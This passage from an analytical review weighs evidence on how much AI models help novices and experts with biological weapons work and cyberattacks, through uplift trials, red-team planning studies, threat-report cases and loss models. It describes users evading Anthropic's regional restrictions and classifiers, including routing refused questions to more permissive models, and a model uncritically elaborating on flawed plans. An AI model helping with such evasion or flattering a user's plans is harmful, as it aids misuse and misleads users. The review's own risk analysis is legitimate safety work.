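These figures apply to a single task. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gave a factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Directly comparing the AI group's four successes with the other group's five gives a factor of 0.79 and a wider interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval and the pooled one have the same upper end by coincidence. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

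Whether AI doubles novices' success rate matters a great deal for expected harm. But doubling that rate would double the risk of an engineered pandemic only if novices accounted for all of the risk, and it would have less effect if most of the risk came from trained scientists or states. The trial also couldn't show whether AI would lead more people to try.

The trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, and outside forecasters had also expected more success than either group achieved. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI multiplied completion of the core tasks by 1.4, researchers would need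 roughly 1,600 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models did not help at all.

### Hands-on skill or wrong advice

The result surprised many experts because the models had done so well in written tests. The trial included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

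One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how to keep a sample sterile, but the user still has to do it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. The AI group also considered the models less helpful at the end of the trial than near the start.

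Hong and colleagues also suggest that participants did not know how to use the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the OpenAI or Google models, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. (The team could not count uploads to Claude.) But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did no better on the cell task, so it isn't clear that encouraging more use would have changed much.

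The results for individual tasks don't fit the tacit knowledge explanation well. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Far more people failed to assemble DNA. Only 18% of the internet group succeeded, although the planning simulations had assumed that 58.5% would. Part of that task is done on a computer, where a language model should be most useful, but Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

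Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then looked more closely at this task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants did, and read the participants' conversations with the models. They concentrated on an early step that needed no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

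In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to complete the task, which suggested that the difficulty was in the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

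| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

More than half of the 60 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who completed it. The 32% is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Some participants may also have chosen badly without following a model's advice. Hands-on work remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, but the recount makes it much harder to treat that obstacle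 as the whole explanation.

This matters for safeguards because AI developers can correct wrong advice by building better models, but they have little control over a user's clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written requests, which novices are likely to write. The low uplift in 2025 may therefore have been partly due to faults that have since disappeared.

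However, better advice doesn't guarantee better results in the lab. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that a model's ability to spot errors planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help somebody rescue a failed experiment. Most of the evidence on 2026 models has this weakness. For instance, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan the same general kind of DNA work but, according to its limitations section, does not directly measure whether they improve experimental outcomes.

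Written tests are also becoming less useful for tracking progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, though recent models have improved on the difficult tasks that remain. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 and found it highly capable, but saw no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models.

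Laboratory robots could reduce the need for manual skill. In an experiment for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a robot to carry out a harmless DNA assembly, and all three runs succeeded. The model's first drafts contained errors, but it consistently corrected them after seeing the error messages. Three runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that failed 30% of the time would have about a one in three chance of succeeding three times in a row. A novice would also need a suitable robot and somebody able to set it up.

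### How hard the skills are to learn

Some biosecurity specialists think that people have overstated the importance of tacit knowledge from the start. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to follow a long procedure reliably or to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

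Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse doesn't require it, so a few weeks of practice could overcome an attacker's lack of laboratory experience. Training materials are widely available, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems.

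The degrees and the competition are weaker evidence than they look, because most of those students had teachers, working laboratories and colleagues to ask, which a lone attacker would lack. The trial is a better test of what people can learn alone, and it partly supports the argument. With no AI and no teacher, most of the internet group learned to handle liquids accurately and to keep cells alive. But only 12% produced the virus, and about 7% completed all three core tasks.

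Eight weeks of half-days may understate what a determined person could do in a year. But participants also avoided some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the stages separately rather than as one project. Active Site notes that the virus they made is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Researchers also can't safely run an open trial to test the central claim, that basic skills are enough for the simplest kind of misuse.

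If Jia and colleagues are right, some of the danger they describe would exist without AI, because skills that people can pick up from videos are part of the baseline. But AI could also make more difference, because better planning helps little when the hands-on step is nearly impossible. If the chance of completing that step is closer to the 41% in the DNA task, most of the improvement in planning could carry over to the whole attempt. The safest way to find out would be to repeat the trial with models that give correct advice.

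### The Los Alamos pilot and the design of later trials

An earlier and much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave weak evidence of greater uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

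On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in three cases with AI and two without. If AI had no effect, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

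The pilot was more informative about how novices and models work together. In preliminary sessions, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk to the user. Volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model largely avoided this, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, though this would also affect students who need help with a machine.

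Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend choosing a task that very few people can complete without AI, because a trial can't detect uplift if nearly everyone succeeds anyway. In the Active Site trial, the problem was the opposite, and few participants succeeded. A very hard task can reveal a dramatic effect, since even a handful of extra successes would stand out. To measure a modest effect, researchers need a task that a fair share of the control group can finish. The Los Alamos team also advises dividing the task into segments and letting people attempt each one even after failing the last, which would help researchers detect both kinds of effect.

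They also argue that uplift studies should focus on describing how AI changes what people do, rather than on statistical significance. The later reanalysis shows why such descriptions are useful, because it found a problem in the notebooks and transcripts that wasn't visible in the success rates. But observing a few people in detail can't show how often AI turns failure into success, which we need to know to estimate the harm AI adds.

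In a post for METR, the Active Site trial's senior author notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still reliable. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading biology benchmarks. The harder requirement was a team of four people who worked on it for more than a year.

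Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating it, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. So the best laboratory evidence on novices concerns models more than a year old, and part of the reason those models helped so little may no longer apply.

Even an up-to-date trial of this kind would cover only the danger of a novice learning established techniques. The METR post points out that studying whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Trials could also underestimate how much AI helps outside them, since users get better at working with AI and other companies build tools that make a model more useful.

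The post accepts that a developer might release a model before a trial is complete if the chance of misuse is low and the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards. That reasoning fails for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Even for a closed model, the developer needs safeguards ready, and classifiers for biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The post therefore urges companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, which would also give them time to reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions the safeguards block.

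## Trials of biological planning and computer-based tasks

In most uplift studies in biology, participants answer technical questions or write a plan for an imaginary attack, and specialists grade the results. These studies are quicker to run than laboratory trials, and they can cover stages of an attack that nobody could safely rehearse.

### Two early studies that found no significant uplift

In early 2024, OpenAI and RAND each published a study that included a group with only internet access, which the MIT exercise had lacked. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some could use both the internet and a research version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack,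 some with the language models available in summer 2023 and others with only the internet.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's result as mild uplift at most, and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. RAND found no significant difference in the plans' viability (P = 0.64).

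RAND's teams used public models and struggled with refusals, so their results show what the models added with safeguards in place. OpenAI's result is closer to what GPT-4 could add without safeguards. Neither study could rule out a moderate effect. A study of 15 teams split evenly has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about one and a half times the usual spread between teams. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are more than three years old.

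### Novices with AI on eight sets of tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from the first half of 2025. The team, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to a virology design exercise that could take 13 hours. Novices with AI could consult several leading models and compare their answers, while the others had only the internet.

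The main result was that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, or 1.6 times as high. Multiplying an attacker's chance of success by 4.16 would therefore be a mistake.

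The results for the six written sets came from ten people, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film. Each alternated between working with AI and without it, so differences in ability largely cancelled out. But ten people can't represent novices in general, and some of the study's participants had experience testing language models. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one of the longer coding tasks.

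| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular biology techniques | – | 25% | 33% |
| Multi-step virology design | 58% | 53% | – |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The comparison favoured the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question of this type, while the experts had 15 to 30. Extra time can't explain the gap between novices with and without AI, because both groups had the same limit.

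On many tasks, the AI alone did better than novices using it. It scored 49% on the molecular biology questions, almost twice as much as the novices it was helping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the models too little. Most tried to check the answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. If so, uplift on such tasks could grow as users learn when to accept an answer, even if the models don't improve.

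The main exception was a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found some of the questions online, so the novices may have contributed less than this gap suggests.

AI made no significant difference to results on the virology design exercise. Zhang and colleagues had given the participants the key paper, and they think this turned a search for information into a reading task. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help with finding the right information, which a patient attacker could partly do without AI. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 15 people did the exercise and the instructions accidentally left out one requirement.

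Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They based this on participants' notes, and someone who never mentioned a refusal may not have asked for anything a model would refuse. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the newest Anthropic model in the study, so the 89.6% figure is poor evidence about the stricter classifiers of 2026. The team suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals. That policy would be dangerous because any vaccine researcher mistaken for an attacker would also get wrong answers.

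Models from the same period produced no significant uplift in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. A large gain on written questions can therefore come with little or no gain in practical work.

### Attack plans by 527 non-experts

Developers' safety frameworks often refer to "significant" or "material" help for non-experts without specifying how much that is. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tried to define it before testing a pre-release model. They counted people as non-experts in biology if they had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. The study involved 527 participants, whom the researchers call "red teams", across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

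Participants received a fictional attacker's biography, a budget and a target, and wrote a plan for each stage of the attack. In every scenario except the nuclear one, which was about smuggling material, the aim was to harm at least 100 people. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups:

- One group planned for a day with only the internet, then revised its plans with AI on a second day.
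- A second group planned for one day with only the internet.
- A third group planned for one day with AI.

Comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two shows how much AI helps someone create a plan. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision is meant to show how much AI improves an existing plan. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from four more hours of work and a fresh look at the problem.

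Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. To count as material uplift, an improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. On a probability scale from 0% to 100%, the minimum was a rise of ten percentage points.

| Domain | Material uplift | AI instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Benchmark from past plots |
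|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological plans met the threshold. Gupta and colleagues report that further training and stronger content filters brought the model below the threshold in a repeat test. Uplift was smallest in biology among the four domains, which is reassuring because the study was much larger than earlier ones.

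However, the ten-point rule is a poor guide to AI-added harm when success is unlikely to begin with. The technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from the AI-assisted biological plans at 2.6%. If the chance without AI had been 1.3%, AI would have doubled the expected harm from such attempts, but the 1.3-point increase would be far too small to count as material under the rule.

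The experts' probabilities were also very uncertain. Specialists in terrorist operations put the chance of mass casualties from the same biological plans at 19.6%, more than seven times the technical experts' estimate. Gupta and colleagues used the lower estimate, which makes sense if an attack must succeed both technically and operationally.

The researchers then compared the plans' chances of success with the record of real plots to judge whether the plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. The benchmarks drawn from that record rest on few cases (only three of 42 radiological plotters used their material), and they vary so much that a 23% chance of delivery meets the benchmark in one domain but would fall short in another. They also measure how past plotters fared, rather than how the participants would have done without AI.

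### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

A trial with novices contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Gupta and colleagues list it as showing a 2.53-fold uplift, with only eight to ten people in each group. Anthropic has since run trials with biologists who have doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which Anthropic gave such biologists 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a difficult virus. Scientists had already published the method. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

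| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that biologists with the model did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. A May 2026 review of uplift research gives their average scores as 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, but neither number appears in the card's text. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group. The card also includes an earlier control group of 11 people, which might explain the difference between the two control scores, but the size of the gain is less certain than its existence.

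Nobody produced a procedure that would have worked, and the best still had two critical failures. A skilled person may notice and correct some fatal errors, and four are easier to fix than ten, so a procedure with fewer errors may be more dangerous even if neither would work as written. The trial did not test whether the biologists could make such corrections in a laboratory, and Anthropic stresses that even experts would find a perfect procedure difficult to carry out.

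Ten other biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The model often elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

In its June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, Anthropic tested whether AI could replace specialist knowledge. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

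If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would normally have been, and the 72.5 days were estimated rather than measured. Still, Anthropic counted the result among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was near the company's threshold for help with new kinds of biological weapon. In a separate trial, five teams of non-experts felt the model had helped them considerably, but every plan they made had critical gaps.

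Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In a separate test, biology experts rated Mythos 5.1's uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower.

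### Whether to worry more about novices or experts

Developers usually ask how much AI helps novices, because there are so many of them. The opposing argument is that AI will make experts dangerous first, because they need less help. A novice has to get through every stage of an attack, and AI may help with only some stages. A trained virologist might lack only one skill, so a model that supplied it could make the whole attempt feasible.

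The disagreement depends on the numbers assumed, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 novices and ten experts attempt an attack over a long period. AI raises a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and only doubles an expert's, from 5% to 10%. AI then adds 0.09 expected successes among the novices and 0.5 among the experts. But if it raised a novice's chance to 1 in 1,000, it would add about 1.0 among the novices. When the starting chance is tiny, AI adds few expected successes unless the relative uplift is very large or a great many people try.

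Gupta and colleagues excluded experts from their study, arguing that experts can already plan such attacks and that safety frameworks are about people whom a model would newly enable. The second point is a fair reading of many frameworks, but it doesn't show that the frameworks should consider only those people. The researchers also worry that including experts would inflate the measured uplift by mixing in existing skill. A controlled trial avoids this by comparing experts who have AI with experts who don't.

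The evidence is mixed on whether experts or novices gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' scores rose more than the students', though neither gain was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found very large gains for novices on written questions. Some experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may simply miss its errors outside their own field. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, knowledgeable users caught mistakes that others carried into their plans, which supports that caution.

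Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of what AI adds to an expert's work. Anthropic's trials come closest, but they end with a written plan. This is a serious gap, because an expert is much better able than a novice to fix a flawed plan. It also matters for the design of safeguards, because blocking basic instructions does little to stop somebody who already knows them, and blocking advanced research affects many legitimate scientists.

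### Five biology cases among Anthropic's users

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involve working scientists rather than novices. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and does not claim that any of them intended harm. All five involved getting around its regional restrictions on Claude.

1. A platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, gave them covert access to Claude. One grant application proposed research that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful, at a military institute. Claude's classifier blocked the requests.
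2. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that these gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.
3. A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It took about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus.
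4. A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the molecules act on targets linked to paralysis.
5. A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Claude's contribution is easiest to judge in the second case, where it was small. In the third, it probably saved a capable scientist days of writing, but the project still needed funding and laboratory work. The first case shows that a single developer may be able to prevent little, because the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban and had the software send more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse.

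The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* is stronger than these cases support, although the article also quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence calling the matter "an incredibly nuanced situation". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, found the cases "chilling". The word "blocked" in that headline is accurate for only part of the activity. The toxin and venom projects went largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep known weapons away from novices.

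Five cases are very weak evidence of how often people misuse AI in biology. Anthropic picked the most notable ones, as it did with the cyber cases in the same report, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models. Careful users also make dangerous work look ordinary, so Anthropic will have missed some misuse of Claude.

Counting every suspicious account would overstate the number of malicious users. Suppose a million people ask about biology, ten of them are malicious, and a classifier flags nine of those ten. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, it will flag about 1,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts will be malicious. Investigators would have to examine each user's work and institution, and might still not learn the user's purpose.

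Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. This search is a little more informative because it covered a defined group and period. Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but doesn't say how many of the rest were worrying. A search of such institutions would also miss a lone attacker. To estimate a rate of misuse, a developer would need to review a random sample of all its biology users, and the sample would have to be enormous if only a few in a million meant harm.

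## Risk models of what AI adds to cyberattack losses

Uplift trials measure what people can do with AI, and incident reports describe what some attackers have done with it, but neither gives the cost in money. Researchers have tried to calculate that cost for cyberattacks, where at least some data on past losses exists. Their risk models apply the formula for AI-added harm to particular kinds of attack.

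### From test scores to dollars

A team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimated these quantities assuming that attackers had no AI, or only AI too weak to help.

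Their worked example is ransomware against small companies. Ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as entering the network, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the files. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery rather than ransom. The expected loss is about $102 million a year.

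The team used two benchmarks to link these numbers to AI. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws. The team asked experts questions such as how likely a given group is to get into a small company's network if a model can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess and a range, discussed the answers with the others, and then revised them.

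According to SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, nine experts took eight weeks to do this for ransomware attacks on small companies, at a cost of $10,000. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for such simulated panels, which are cheap and quick enough to keep up with changing threats. However, five personas played by one model are likely to share its mistakes.

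Claude also made estimates for small-company ransomware so the team could compare them with the human ones. The table shows Claude's most likely values and the annual losses found by multiplying them.

| | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
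| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual losses | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

With the AI of late 2025, no step in the attack becomes more than about 11 percentage points more likely to succeed, but these increases compound, and the chance of completing every step rises by 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks at the time. Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% by July 2026, so on that benchmark the last column is already closer to current AI than the middle one.

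Multiplying the most likely values hides how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues therefore ran a simulation 100,000 times, each time drawing a value for every quantity from an expert's range and multiplying the values. With the AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of results ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

The human experts expected much larger increases in total losses than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. The experts also disagreed with each other most about these quantities, which have no upper limit. One expert gave the same estimate for a quantity at every level of AI capability.

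Even the inputs that come from data are unstable. The recovery cost comes from surveys by the security company Sophos, in which the average for companies of all sizes fell by 46% between 2024 and 2025. The same fall among small companies would cut the $102 million by more than a third, even if AI did not change.

### Why some estimates fell

With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose most for phishing by amateurs who redirect invoice payments. They also rose for data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, small-company ransomware, and infrastructure sabotage at small and large sites. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, which were ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states.

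Claude's rationale for the rise in phishing was that AI can research targets and write personalised emails. That fits the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which AI-written emails got over four times as many clicks as ordinary spam. But Cybench and BountyBench test hacking, not persuasion, so they are least relevant to phishing, which had the largest estimated increase.

The falls have two causes. First, Claude judged that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Second, small reductions in each factor compound, so cutting all four by 10% lowers the total by 34%.

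The other cause is in Claude's estimates, not in attackers' behavior. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often narrowed the range of possible values, which can lower the average even when the most likely value rises. The simulation calculates the average of a quantity such as damage from its lowest, most likely and highest values, giving the most likely value four times the weight of each of the others. Suppose an attack without AI most likely costs $1 million but could cost from $0.2 million to $13.8 million. The average is $3 million. If Claude then estimates that an AI-assisted attack most likely costs $1.2 million, with a range of $0.6 million to $1.8 million, the average drops to $1.2 million. The most likely damage has risen by 20%, but the expected damage has fallen by 60% because the estimate no longer includes the rare, very costly attack.

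The falls are therefore poor evidence that AI makes espionage or large ransomware attacks less harmful. Skilled attackers could stop using AI if it slowed them down, and the Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in 2026 found it useful for keeping malware undetected. Better defences can't explain the falls, because the models hold defences constant.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

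In a discussion below SaferAI's account, a reader argued that asking experts directly for the total annual damage would give better estimates than multiplying dozens of narrow estimates. The number of attacks might rise sharply once criminals found a method profitable, and companies would spend more on defence once losses mounted. An expert estimating the total can consider such reactions, but the models treat each factor as independent of the rest.

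This assumption can substantially change the estimate. Suppose that in half of all years, ten groups each cause $1 million in damage, and in the other half, good profits attract 30 groups that each cause $3 million. The true average is $50 million a year, but multiplying the average number of groups (20) by the average damage per group ($2 million) gives only $40 million.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each imagine a different scenario. A detailed model also shows which step contributes most to the risk, unlike a single total. The reader answered that if experts agree on the details but not on the total, a model built from the details hides their disagreement. Both points are sound, so it seems reasonable to use detailed models to decide which defences to improve and direct estimates to check the total. SaferAI hopes to use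 both methods but has not yet compared its models with records of real incidents.

### An estimate of $68 billion a year

Murray and colleagues modelled narrow parts of cybercrime, which don't add up to a total. Anterola and colleagues instead started with the estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and divided it among ten types of attack, grouped into five tiers by the attackers' skill. For each type, they assumed how many more attempts AI would lead to and how often those attempts would succeed.

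For phishing that steals accounts, for example, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. They then assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the added attempts succeed, causing another $19.2 billion in losses a year. For Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated a total of $67.9 billion a year across all ten types, assuming anyone could use it through a public service.

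| Attackers | Losses without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled criminals attacking in bulk | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraudsters and smaller ransomware crews | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Organised groups attacking large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| The two most skilled tiers, including states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| All | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

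To compare ways of releasing the model, they multiplied these amounts by factors representing how much of its capability attackers could still use. Publishing the weights would double the added harm to $135.8 billion. A public service with safety filters would reduce it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted users would reduce it to about $0.3 billion.

The filters seem to prevent $28.6 billion in losses, but they would prevent that much only if attackers had no other model to use. The factors are the researchers' own guesses, which they describe as targets for auditors to check. The result for vetted users is especially sensitive to these guesses. If the factors for the two lowest tiers were ten times higher, the added harm would be about $1.6 billion, above the team's reference point of $1 billion a year.

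### How far the $68 billion moves

| Change to one assumption | AI-added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion in total | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion in total | $135.8 billion |
| The total excludes $100 billion of spending on defence | $54.3 billion |
| The AI never completes a simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels half the harm added by the two lowest tiers | $43.1 billion |
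| Existing attackers also succeed more often | $164 billion |

The figures for defence spending and existing attackers are recalculations from the team's inputs, and the others are its own.

Only one part of the estimate depends directly on a test of the AI. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, so Anterola and colleagues assumed that 60% of the extra attacks on large companies would succeed. If the model had failed every time, the total would still have been $49.9 billion, because most of the added harm comes from assumed increases in phishing, fraud and simple malware. Even a developer that measured its model's hacking ability perfectly would therefore learn little about whether the total was right.

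Even that part is uncertain. When the team instead multiplied the chances of the individual steps, taken from Murray and colleagues' small-company model, it got 8.4% rather than 60%. The team does not resolve this discrepancy, and using 8.4% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

The estimate depends more on whether AI also helps existing attackers. The $67.9 billion counts only losses from extra attempts. It assumes that the original 80 million phishing attempts still succeed 10% of the time, although those criminals could use the same AI. If existing attackers in the three lower tiers reached the success rates assumed for the extra attempts, AI would add about $164 billion.

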